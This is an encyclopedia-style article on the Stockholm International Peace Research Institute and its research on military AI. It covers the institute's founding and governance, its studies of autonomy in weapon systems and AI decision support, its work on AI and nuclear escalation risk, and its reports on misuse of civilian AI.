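# SIPRI's research programme on military AI and autonomy: its history, organisation and funding

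## What SIPRI is and how it is governed

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is a Swedish foundation that studies armed conflict, weapons and the agreements that limit them. It is based in Solna, just outside Stockholm, and journalists know it mostly for its figures on military spending and the arms trade. It also studies military AI, meaning artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from sorting intelligence to guiding weapons. A small team, the Governance of AI Programme, does most of that research. How far readers can rely on the team's work depends partly on what the Swedish state can tell SIPRI to do, since the state founded the institute and still pays some of its costs.

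### The founding

In 1964 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, suggested creating a peace research institute to mark 150 years of unbroken peace, according to SIPRI's *History*. Sweden last went to war in 1814, when it fought a short war with Norway (SIPRI, 2014).

By the autumn, a committee of the Swedish Parliament (1964) expected the Government to appoint an inquiry, and the foreign minister, Torsten Nilsson, did so on 11 December. He named six people, including the ambassador Alva Myrdal as chair and the physicist Hannes Alfvén. The commission reported in January 1966. Nilsson summarised its proposals, and the objections to them, in the bill he put forward on 11 March, the Swedish Government's *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition nr 76 år 1966* (1966).

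The commission wanted the planned institute to start with disarmament and arms regulation, because it thought researchers could produce work there that negotiators would use. Its suggested first projects included studies of biological weapons and a comparison of different countries' earthquake records, which mattered for policing a ban on nuclear tests. It also suggested anticipating legal disputes that new technology might cause, for instance over new ways of extracting water.

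Some of the bodies that Nilsson consulted disliked the plan. The office that oversaw Sweden's universities would have preferred a body that coordinated other people's research, and thought the underlying conflicts of interest between states deserved more attention than arms control. A Swedish peace society thought technical disarmament research mattered little and wanted the institute to study why states distrust each other. Nilsson kept the focus on disarmament but narrowed what it meant. He wanted the institute to examine how armaments contribute to conflict and which political, psychological, economic or technical difficulties hinder agreements, not to design advanced arms control systems. He also wrote that Swedish state authorities should have no influence on the content of the research.

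Parliament's appropriations committee backed him on 29 April. The Swedish Parliament's *Statsutskottets utlåtande nr 88 år 1966* (1966) endorsed an independent foundation and a first yearly grant of 900,000 kronor. The First Chamber, one of Parliament's two houses at the time, debated the matter on 6 May. According to the Swedish Parliament's *Riksdagens protokoll* (1966), nobody in the debate opposed the institute outright, but a conservative member named Virgin doubted that its work could be as strictly objective as the Government promised, because researchers have political opinions and ties to their home countries. That doubt still applies to any institute of this kind. Virgin wanted the institute to begin cautiously, by supporting and coordinating research done elsewhere. He forced a counted vote on that point and lost by 103 to 20. The chamber then approved the institute and its funding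 without a count.

Accounts of the founding give both May and July 1966. The Swedish Parliament made the decision in May, and its *Riksdagens skrivelse till Konungen* (1966), the formal letter informing the King of the decision, is dated 10 May. (The English translation printed with the letter wrongly attributes the decision to the "Swedish Government".) The institute itself dates from 1 July, the first day of the budget year for which Parliament had voted the grant, and the agreed pay grades for its staff took effect the same day.

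### The statutes and the government's powers

The founding documents set out intentions for SIPRI, but the rules in force are in its *Statutes*, which have 17 short paragraphs. The Government adopted the *Statutes* in May 1994, and they were last changed on 22 February 2018.

Under §1 the foundation consists of the funds that the Swedish Parliament "or others" allocate to its purpose. Myrdal's commission had also accepted outside money, but only on a limited scale and mainly for single projects. The share of outside money has since grown considerably, and the parliamentary grant made up about a quarter of operating income in 2025, according to the accounts in SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026).

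§2 sets out SIPRI's purpose, which is to conduct "scientific research on questions of conflict and cooperation" that matter for international peace and security, and so help people understand what makes peaceful solutions and a stable peace possible. The paragraph is broad and mentions no weapon or technology, so the institute could take up artificial intelligence without a change to its mandate.

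Under §3, the foundation is led by a Governing Board with a chair and seven to nine other members, all appointed by the Government. Their terms last up to five years, and the Government can renew them once. Before the Government appoints anyone, the sitting board, the staff unions and the Research Staff Collegium (the director and all researchers and research assistants) propose candidates. The text does not specify whether the Government must choose from those candidates.

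The board appoints the director under §6, after consulting the collegium and the unions, again for up to five years with one possible renewal. The Government has no direct part in the choice under the 2018 text, though some encyclopedia pages still state that it appoints the director. The 1966 bill did give the Government that power, against the advice of Myrdal's commission, which had wanted the board to decide. Most recently, in March 2025, SIPRI chose Karim Haggag of Egypt to succeed Dan Smith, and Haggag took up the post that September.

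The board decides important questions about SIPRI's activities, organisation and finances (§8), and the director decides the rest. Research plans go through the collegium (§10), so researchers discuss them before the board or the director rules on them.

The Government appoints two auditors for five financial years at a time (§15) to examine the accounts and how the board and the director have run the institute. SIPRI must send the annual financial statement and the auditors' report to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs before 1 March each year (§16). The last paragraph of the statutes exempts the foundation from inspection under a 1929 law on the supervision of foundations, so these auditors are the main outside check that the statutes provide.

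The Swedish Government therefore appoints the board that chooses the director, picks the auditors and sees the accounts, while Parliament approves the core grant. The statutes give ministers no power to set research topics, hold back publications or dismiss researchers, and they reserve no board seats for officials. A government that wanted to pressure SIPRI would realistically have to use board appointments or funding, both of which work slowly and indirectly. The board's make-up gives some reassurance, because although its chair, Stefan Löfven, is a former Swedish prime minister, he was the only Swede among the eight members SIPRI listed for 2025.

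Alva Myrdal later wrote that SIPRI's international staff had "scrupulously kept its independence" (reprinted in Science for Peace's *In memoriam*, 1986). She was not a neutral witness, since she had planned the institute and her husband Gunnar had chaired its board until 1973. The formal rules are better evidence of independence, though a researcher could still soften a finding to please a funder.

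### How SIPRI works

SIPRI bases its data, analysis and recommendations on open sources, such as published budgets, company reports and official statements. It says it has around 100 people, including researchers, support staff and board members.

SIPRI's best-known products are its databases on transfers of major weapons, military spending, the largest arms companies and multilateral peace operations. The *SIPRI Yearbook*, first published in 1969, combines new data with a review of the past year in armaments, conflict and arms control. In 2025 SIPRI held four major data launches, on arms transfers, military expenditure, nuclear forces and the arms industry. By its own count, it featured in more than 78,000 news stories and blogs that year.

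Much of the remaining work takes place in private. Researchers brief diplomats and officials, including those of the EU and NATO, and teach courses, including one in Stockholm in May 2025 for a delegation from the Saudi foreign ministry. They also run small meetings of invited experts, such as a two-day workshop on bias in military AI in February 2025 with participants from governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross, OpenAI and the data company Palantir. SIPRI published a report on the same subject that August.

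An outsider can check a SIPRI spending figure against the budget it came from, but not what an official or a company employee said at a closed workshop, or how much it shaped the later report. None of SIPRI's four data launches in 2025 was about AI, and its reputation for careful counting does not automatically extend to its work on that subject. Readers have to weigh the arguments in that work themselves.

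### Where the AI work sits

SIPRI sorts its research into three areas, each with several parts:

- Armament and disarmament has five parts: weapons of mass destruction, arms and military spending, dual-use and arms trade control (dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses), emerging military and security technologies, and SIPRI's share in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium.
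- Conflict, peace and security deals with peacekeeping and the management of conflicts, and has separate strands for Europe, Asia, Africa, and the Middle East together with North Africa.
- Peace and development takes in peacebuilding, food security, the risks of climate change, the way societies are governed, and an initiative called Environment of Peace.

SIPRI places AI under "emerging military and security technologies", which is part of the first area. As of April 2026, SIPRI's web page *Emerging military and security technologies* listed seven research initiatives in this part. Four directly concerned AI and autonomy: autonomy in weapon systems, artificial intelligence, emerging technologies and international humanitarian law, and responsible innovation in AI. The other three were cybersecurity, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and "technology convergence", which is about how new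 and older technologies affect one another. By September SIPRI had added quantum technologies.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, since a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by fixed rules can meet the definition. Much military AI is not a weapon. For example, a program that suggests targets to an officer, who then decides whether to strike, is decision support.

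International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how wars may be fought and protects people who do not fight. Its core is in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and take precautions. Lawyers disagree about how people can meet those duties when a machine picks the target, and much of SIPRI's writing on autonomy addresses this question.

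Governments have discussed autonomous weapon systems mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty framework whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. These discussions began in 2014 and in recent years have taken place in a group of governmental experts. The group works by consensus, so a few states can hold up a result. SIPRI has no vote, but its researchers attend, publish papers for the delegates and organise events alongside the sessions, as they did in Geneva in March 2025. Vincent Boulanin, who heads SIPRI's AI work, has addressed the expert group several times, according to his SIPRI staff page, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*.

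The headings so far are research subjects. SIPRI also groups its staff into programmes, each with a director, and these do not match the subjects exactly. For example, the Dual-Use and Arms Trade Control Programme shares its name with one part of the research map, but the part that contains AI has no matching "emerging technologies programme". Most of the researchers SIPRI lists under that part belong to the Governance of AI Programme, which Boulanin directs.

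The Governance of AI Programme is fairly new, and its name is newer than its work. In February 2023, when SIPRI (2023) reported on an international summit on military AI in The Hague, it still described Boulanin as a senior researcher on emerging military and security technologies. The author notes to an earlier report by Richards, Brockmann and Boulanin place Kolja Brockmann in the Dual-Use and Arms Trade Control programme, but say only that Boulanin and Luke Richards work "on emerging military and security technologies". The new title was in use by about the summer of 2024, the date of a fellowship placement listed on *Vivianne Manlai*, SIPRI's page for a former intern in the Governance of AI Programme. The change therefore probably happened between early 2023 and mid-2024. The technology heading is older, but its starting date is harder to establish.

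By its 60th anniversary, SIPRI had chosen AI as one of the subjects to present to the parliament that pays its core grant. On 9 June 2026 it launched that year's *Yearbook* at an open meeting of Parliament's Committee on Foreign Affairs, in the former First Chamber. SIPRI's experts were to discuss nuclear arms control, military uses of AI, and the role of space in modern warfare (SIPRI 2026). Questions that committee members had sent in beforehand took priority.

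## How SIPRI came to study autonomy in weapons

In 1987, decades before it had a team for military AI, SIPRI published *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, a book edited by Allan Din and written by experts from six countries. The United States was then working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles that would have depended heavily on computers. SIPRI describes the book as the first attempt at a broad overview of machine intelligence in international security.

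Din opened the book with the prospects for AI, and the second part explained its concepts and hardware. The third part covered weapons and strategy, including the automated battlefield and the software that missile defence would need. The last four of the twelve chapters covered arms control, including how computers could help to monitor treaties and simulate nuclear strategy. There Din presented ARMCO-1, an expert system (a program that applies rules written by specialists) for nuclear arms control. The book treated AI as both a danger and a possible help to disarmament, and focused mainly on how computers would affect decisions. SIPRI returned to that question in 2025, after a decade spent mostly studying weapons.

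SIPRI does not seem to have run a continuous project between Din's book and the present work. Its list of publications on autonomy has no entries between 1987 and November 2015. The list leaves out *Yearbook* chapters, so the institute may have published shorter pieces in those years.

Outside pressure revived the subject. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons (Blanchard and Goussac, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The next year a UN human rights expert urged governments to adopt national moratoriums, and the CCW states agreed to start discussions in 2014. Ian Anthony and Chris Holland covered these events in a section of the 2014 *Yearbook* chapter *Conventional arms control and military confidence building* (Anthony, Grip and Holland). Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban,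 calls the section SIPRI's first on fully autonomous weapons on its web page *The governance of autonomous weapons*, and reports that Anthony and Holland concluded that the legal framework had to develop in step with the technology.

Vincent Boulanin joined the institute in 2014. *Humanitarian arms control*, which he and Grip wrote for the following *Yearbook*, described the first CCW expert meeting, held over four days in May 2014. Delegates disagreed about what "autonomous" meant and whether they needed a definition yet. Austria proposed a moratorium on testing and development, which Spain called premature and France opposed because it might hamper civilian research. Germany suggested more discussion of how states check the legality of new weapons. Boulanin's next papers examined these legal checks and the definition of "autonomous".

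The sustained programme dates from about 2015 only in the sense that he began to publish regularly on autonomy that year.

### The first papers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to the protocol to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy in Weapon Systems* appeared in November 2015. SIPRI's launch notice, which seems to refer to this paper, describes the difficulty of reviewing weapons with autonomous features and a call for states to cooperate and share information.

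Article 36 reviews were a practical place to start because the duty to conduct them already exists, so a government can improve its reviews whether or not it wants a new treaty. The drawback is that each state judges its own weapons. SIPRI later held a conference on the reviews for practitioners and outside experts, and Boulanin and his colleague Maaike Verbruggen published a second study of them in December 2017.

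SIPRI next took up the question of definition. The working paper *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems: A Primer on Autonomy* (Boulanin 2016) responded to CCW states that had asked for a clearer account of the concept and the technology. It drew on published literature and interviews with experts. Most of its headings reappear in the much larger report of 2017.

### The 2017 mapping study

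*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) presented the results of a one-year study meant to give diplomats a common base of facts. The study covered how autonomy works, what existing weapons can do with it, what speeds or slows its development, and where innovation happens.

Besides reading and interviewing, they collected two sets of data. One covered military research projects in the ten largest arms-producing countries and China. The other covered weapons and unarmed military robots with autonomous functions, in use or under development in twelve countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Sweden. For each system they recorded the type, purpose, users, stage of development and autonomous capabilities. By April 2017 they had 381 systems, of which 175 were armed and 195 were unarmed. It was unclear whether the other 11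 were armed. More than half of the 381 were aircraft.

They defined autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, by having its programming interact with its surroundings. Sensors collect data, software turns the data into a decision, and motors or other hardware act on it. The software can be very simple. A landmine in effect follows one rule, which is to explode if the weight on it falls within a certain range.

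Boulanin and Verbruggen assessed the autonomy of each function separately, whereas experts often rank whole machines by how autonomous they are. A drone that navigates by itself may still leave every decision about firing to a person, so a single label for the drone would not show who decides to fire, which matters most. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted five kinds of function, and many systems had more than one.

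| Function | What the machine does by itself | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Steers, follows a route or a soldier, takes off and lands | 277 |
| Targeting | Finds, tracks, ranks or selects targets, and sometimes attacks them | at least 154 |
| Intelligence | Detects things such as explosives or gunfire, maps terrain | at least 56 |
| Interoperability | Works together with other machines or with troops | 55 |
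| Health management | Recharges, refuels or detects its own faults | 42 |

Of the 154 systems in the targeting figure, the researchers could confirm that only 49, about 13 per cent of the whole dataset, were able to attack without an operator's direct involvement. In another 50, software points out targets and a person decides whether to fire. A further 24 are surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed, that pass on information about targets. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining 31 were able to fire by themselves.

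#### An example: air defence

Air defence systems shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. Boulanin and Verbruggen divided the work of these systems into detection, identification, prioritisation and engagement, and then examined where people were involved.

After radar detects an object, the Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at close range, calculates whether the object is approaching, whether it will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. It fires only at objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust. To protect airliners, operators usually supply air defence systems with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Larger missile defence systems often also send an electronic query. A reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile.

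If several threats arrive at once, a close-range gun generally targets the most urgent one. Israel's Iron Dome estimates where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting.

The last step has two modes. Either a person must approve each launch, or the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Boulanin and Verbruggen assumed that close-range guns normally use the second mode, because these guns are the last line of defence, but they found too little public information to compare the rules that different armed forces follow. Open sources showed how the machines work but gave much less information about how people use them, which is a serious gap because the debate about human control is about that use.

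Engineers built the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War, and at least 89 countries now have such systems. A treaty banning every weapon that can select and attack targets by itself would cover these systems unless it exempted them.

A human decision does not guarantee a good result either. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, took it for an attacking fighter. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded from this that human supervision can itself cause problems if the crew lacks training or the display is too complex to read in an emergency.

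#### Findings and limits

Most of the weapons that could attack by themselves were defensive. The exception was loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find a target. The study identified four operational models that could work fully autonomously, all Israeli. People decided beforehand where and for how long these weapons would search and what kind of target they could hit.

Target recognition software was crude. It compared sensor readings with stored patterns and could usually recognise only large military objects such as tanks, aircraft and radars. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons that used such software to detect people, and they could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Errors increased in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Machine learning seemed likely to produce better results, but its use in weapons was still experimental because developers could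 not reliably predict how a trained system would react to unfamiliar data.

The study also reported that armed forces wanted autonomy for speed, reach and lower staffing costs, but that distrust among soldiers, legal constraints and the difficulty of testing held them back. Civilian companies led innovation in autonomy, although their products usually needed changes before a military could use them.

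SIPRI did not claim that its dataset was complete. It draws on open sources, which would miss secret programmes and may repeat manufacturers' sales claims. It leaves out guided munitions, partly because mapping them would have taken a separate study. The figures count models, so they do not show how many weapons any country has. The country coverage is also slightly inconsistent, since the chapter on systems that protect tanks includes South Africa, which is not among the twelve countries.

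The study's biggest problem is now its age. Its data stop in April 2017, and SIPRI's list of autonomy studies up to September 2025 includes no second edition. The study still clearly explains how these weapons work, but it is a poor guide to what they can do today.

### From full autonomy to limits on use

SIPRI released the study in November 2017, as the CCW's formal expert group met for the first time. The study's eight recommendations mostly concerned how to hold the discussion. Boulanin and Verbruggen wanted delegates to discuss autonomy in particular functions, using case studies of real weapons. They also recommended looking beyond targeting to swarms and intelligence processing, learning from carmakers and the aerospace industry, and considering how to stop armed groups from turning civilian robots into weapons.

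Their most contentious advice was to move away from "full" autonomy and study how machines change human control. Boulanin argued in SIPRI's press release that autonomy "will never completely replace" people, since people always write the programs and set the plans. This is true but does not answer the case for a ban. Human Rights Watch objected to weapons that choose and attack targets without human input, and a weapon can do that while following a program that a person wrote.

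The advice did lead to the useful question of what human control should consist of in practice. SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross addressed it in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published in June 2020. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) cites that study for limits that people can build in before a weapon is used, on the types of target, the length of the operation and the area it covers.

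These limits help because a commander has to make the legal judgement before switching the weapon on. Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon over empty desert. The judgement that no civilians are at risk may be correct at launch but wrong two hours later if a convoy of refugees arrives. A shorter flight over a smaller area makes such a change less likely. A weapon that can attack only radars also doesn't have to distinguish combatants from civilians.

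Blanchard and Bruun distinguish limits set in advance from live supervision, for example through a switch that stops the weapon. Supervision requires time and a working connection. Some systems that protect tanks must react within milliseconds, too fast for a person to step in, so people must rely almost entirely on the limits set in advance.

From 2021 to 2023, SIPRI researchers followed this with three legal studies: one on the human involvement that international humanitarian law (IHL) requires, one on who is responsible for violations, and one on what the law permits and prohibits.

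### Decision support and bias

SIPRI notes that since 2023 the international discussion has spread from autonomous weapons to other military uses of AI. Reports from Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to decision support. In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun compared autonomous weapons with AI decision support to help governments decide whether to deal with them together. They drew on earlier SIPRI research, published literature and consultations with selected experts, so they contribute an argument rather than new data.

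They divided military targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon acts only in the third. Decision support can be used in any phase, although its use for setting overall goals is probably still mostly a hope. A program may, for instance, propose someone as a target because that person's daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters.

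The two also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision support program makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. This human check may not prevent the harm, because people tend to trust automated advice over their own judgement, and an officer working at speed may approve whatever appears on the screen. Autonomous weapons plainly need an Article 36 review, but it is less clear whether decision support programs do.

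The same weapon can belong in either category, depending on how its crew uses it. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it engages targets by itself. The presence of both modes in one system supports SIPRI's practice of examining functions.

Blanchard and Bruun gave governments three options:

- Adding decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons would use a decade of expertise, but those talks are deliberately neutral about technology and could miss problems specific to AI.
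- A separate process could cover more ground, at the price of extra time and possibly contradictory rules.
- Leaving decision support within general discussions of military AI would be flexible, but would probably produce only vague guidance.

They thought the evidence could justify any of these and recommended that states consider a dedicated process and commission more research. The comparison is more useful than the recommendation, which does not settle the hard choice among the options.

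Bias is another problem that the two technologies share. A biased system works differently for different groups of people, for example by gender or race. If the data in the targeting program described above represent one ethnic group badly, the program may wrongly flag more civilians from that group, and an officer who relies on it may then attack people whom the law protects. In August 2025 SIPRI published *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo.

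### What SIPRI recommends to governments

Blanchard and Goussac's September 2025 report is the institute's fullest recent statement on policy. They interviewed representatives of states from all five UN regional groups and people from non-governmental organisations. The interviews were confidential, and Blanchard and Goussac do not give the number when they describe their method, so readers cannot check how widely the interviewees shared a view.

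They found that governments privately weigh many considerations, including timing, legitimacy and who would take part in an agreement, although the public debate looks like a simple choice for or against a binding treaty. They also found broad support for the CCW as the place to talk, and blamed the slow progress on a lack of political will and leadership. That diagnosis may be too generous, because states can agree on a forum and still disagree about whether it should produce any binding rules.

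The paper recommended that governments be open about their positions on the full range of options. It advised those that want any kind of agreement to build on the "rolling text", a draft that the CCW expert group has worked on since 2024. It also recommended that policy on autonomous weapons take account of the risks that decision support shares with them. The timing mattered because the group's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2026, when a CCW review conference was to meet. The talks had also spread from Geneva to New York during 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the latest *Yearbook*.

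SIPRI reported that Bruun, Blanchard and Goussac monitored the expert group's session in September 2025. The institute has also run a two-day exercise in which participants used scenarios to test possible limits on autonomous weapons. This contact helps the researchers write about what delegates need. It also makes diplomats a source for the research as well as its main audience, and some of their governments help to pay for it.

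Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, seeks a prohibition and presses governments to support it. Blanchard and Goussac instead compare the advantages and drawbacks of treaties, political declarations, legal guidance and new expert bodies, and expressly avoid choosing one solution. They do think rules are needed, however. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, an article for the news site Transformer, Blanchard called a coherent approach to regulation more urgent than ever.

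Supporters of a ban could object that another list of options suits governments that would rather keep talking. Several interviewees warned that states sometimes treat a political declaration as the end of the matter, which supports that worry. Blanchard and Goussac answer that no single agreement can deal with every concern, so states should pursue other measures while they develop the draft text, which could also become the basis of a treaty. This is sensible advice for governments that already want rules, but it gives them little leverage over those that do not, which can still use the consensus rule to block a result.

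## How the work spread to nuclear risk, civilian AI and industry

SIPRI's studies of autonomy dealt mainly with conventional arms such as air defence guns and loitering weapons. In 2018 its researchers also began holding workshops on AI and nuclear weapons. They later studied civilian AI and, most recently, the companies that sell AI to armed forces.

### Nuclear risk

Nuclear-armed states use computers to detect attacks, pass on orders and guide missiles, so advances in AI could affect each task. With a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, SIPRI ran a two-year project on how machine learning and autonomy might affect strategic stability, which usually means that no nuclear-armed state has a reason to use its nuclear weapons first.

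The project began with regional workshops, where AI experts met people who worked on arms control, nuclear strategy and regional security. SIPRI then published a volume of essays for each region.

| Region | Workshop | Volume and editor |
|---|---|---|
| Euro-Atlantic | Stockholm, May 2018 | May 2019, Vincent Boulanin |
| East Asia | September 2018, with the Chinese research institute CICIR | October 2019, Lora Saalman |
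| South Asia | February 2019, with the Pathfinder Foundation of Colombo | April 2020, Petr Topychkanov |

After a fourth workshop in New York, the three editors and two colleagues, Fei Su and Peldán Carlsson, published a concluding report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, in June 2020. As SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* explains, they warned nuclear-armed states against adopting AI too early. An immature system could fail, or people could misuse it, and a crisis could then escalate accidentally or inadvertently into nuclear war. Escalation is accidental if it follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act, and inadvertent if a state acts deliberately but doesn't expect its rival to escalate in response.

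A well-known near miss in 1983 shows the accidental kind. A partly automated Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer Stanislav Petrov doubted the alarm and chose not to report it. If the system had passed such alarms straight to the leadership, his doubt would have had no effect.

Saalman thought AI unlikely to trigger nuclear use by itself, since regional tensions and misread signals also matter. Boulanin said that governments had disclosed so little that any answer about when and how states would adopt AI for nuclear purposes was still speculative. The 2020 report therefore gives the five researchers' expert judgement of a danger that nobody could measure. It proposed that nuclear-armed states work together on basic AI safety problems, explore how AI could help arms control, and agree on concrete limits to AI in their nuclear forces.

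#### Beyond a human in the loop

Governments took up a narrower idea, that of keeping a "human in the loop", which means that a person must take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces how this promise spread. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made it in 2022. The United States put the same wording into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but had dropped it by November, after consulting allies. The wording returned in 2024 in a non-binding document from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries endorsed the document, including Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers. China did not, but that November President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control the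 decision to use nuclear weapons.

No agreement dealt solely with AI and nuclear weapons, and the promise left many questions unanswered. Su and colleagues wanted states to discuss how much human control is needed and to set red lines for the kinds of AI that nuclear forces may use.

In October 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues) added an objection that officials from states without nuclear weapons had raised in private. They feared that a rule about human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Su and colleagues also warned about automation bias. A president may keep the formal power to decide but choose from options that a program has selected, on the basis of threats that a program has identified.

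The human-control promise also does nothing about AI outside nuclear forces. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examined that problem in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, which SIPRI (2025) published in June. One of their pathways to nuclear use, with a detail about launch on warning from the October report, runs as follows:

1. Country A adds AI to its conventional forces. Software helps it find mobile missile launchers, and better guidance helps its missiles hit them.
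2. Country B has a small nuclear arsenal and needs those launchers to retaliate if A attacks. It starts to doubt that enough of them would survive.
3. B builds more weapons, or prepares to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. Launching on warning protects its missiles but leaves very little time to check whether the warning is true.
4. A crisis breaks out. B's leaders fear losing their nuclear forces if they wait, which gives them a reason to strike first. A's leaders may also feel bold enough to attack B's launchers with conventional weapons.
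5. B detects an incoming missile, or believes that it has, and uses its nuclear weapons before it can lose them.

People make every important decision here and neither country has put AI into its nuclear forces, yet both could end up in a nuclear war without breaking their promise of human control.

Chernavskikh and Palayer see this pathway as more dangerous for smaller nuclear forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, than for large and varied arsenals. They expect the larger arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, silos and many airbases at about the same time. It is hard to say how much of the danger comes from AI, since accurate missiles and good satellites would alarm a small nuclear power even without it. They present their paper as a first step and do not settle whether AI creates new risks or worsens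 old ones.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how dangerous short warning times can be between nuclear-armed states, and how hard it is to attribute that danger to AI. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, one of which struck an airbase in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues describe the missiles as having AI-based guidance and target recognition, and suggest that Pakistan now has a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But their source for the AI guidance is a Pakistani research centre, so both that claim and the 30 to 45 second estimate come from one side of the conflict. The missile's speed and the short distance would have left Pakistan very little time even with conventional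 guidance.

Chernavskikh and Palayer also considered decision support systems, which may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action. Such software can predict well where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile's flight follows physical laws. Judging whether an enemy general is bluffing is much harder, and a leader who has seen the software predict missile paths well may trust it too much on this.

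They proposed military hotlines, cross-checks between independent sources of information, and training that teaches users to question a system's advice. The October report suggested that nuclear-armed states tell one another which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and that a UN body study the risks. Rival governments could take these modest steps without revealing much about their weapons, but the steps would not remove country B's underlying fear of what country A's weapons can do.

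SIPRI's nuclear specialists share this work with the AI team. Chernavskikh belongs to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme and Palayer to the Governance of AI Programme, and researchers from both led sessions at SIPRI's workshop on AI and nuclear weapons in June 2025. That September, diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, attended another SIPRI workshop in Stockholm on whether military AI creates new escalation risks. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) examined the September 2026 AI summit between the presidents of the two leading AI powers and made recommendations for the dialogue due to follow.

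### Civilian AI

Most of the companies and universities that advance AI do not build weapons, but others can use their work for violence. SIPRI studied this problem before chatbots made it prominent. In March 2019 it warned that advances in 3D printing, AI and robotics could make biological weapons easier to develop and produce. In November 2020 it published a report by Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards on responsible AI research.

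Diplomatic forums also did not cover the conversion of civilian AI into weapons very well, because they dealt with military and civilian AI separately. The talks on autonomous weapons and the REAIM summits dealt with military AI, while the negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, left out military uses.

In 2023 SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs launched a three-year, EU-funded initiative on responsible innovation, which means anticipating and reducing harmful uses of a technology while developing it. In the first online dialogue, that September, 15 experts discussed how someone might misuse peaceful research. By 2025 the organisers had held seven such dialogues, six closed roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students, four roundtables with professors and two public panels. One webinar covered what AI developers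 could learn from biology, where laboratories have long-established rules on safety and security.

These events and a review of published literature led to SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, which Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink wrote in November 2025. They sorted the risks by how the harm comes about.

Misuse is the most obvious risk. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, someone released a fake recording in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The candidate lost, though nobody has established that the recording decided the result or that Russia made it. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom demands and write threats.

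People can misuse almost any technology, and the three writers give the example of the terrorist group ISIS, which favoured Toyota pick-up trucks. They argue that AI differs because it lets people with few skills or resources do things that used to require experts, lets them act on a much larger scale, and may offer new means of harm. In one experiment, researchers showed that a generative model could design new toxic molecules.

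Accidents can happen without a malicious user. For example, chatbots that produce many small errors may gradually make public information less reliable. If a cyberattack then paralysed part of a country, the government might struggle to correct a false rumour about who was responsible, and public pressure for retaliation could grow. Structural risks come from AI's wider effects on society and relations between states. For instance, releasing a very capable model for anyone to download may change how countries compete in military technology.

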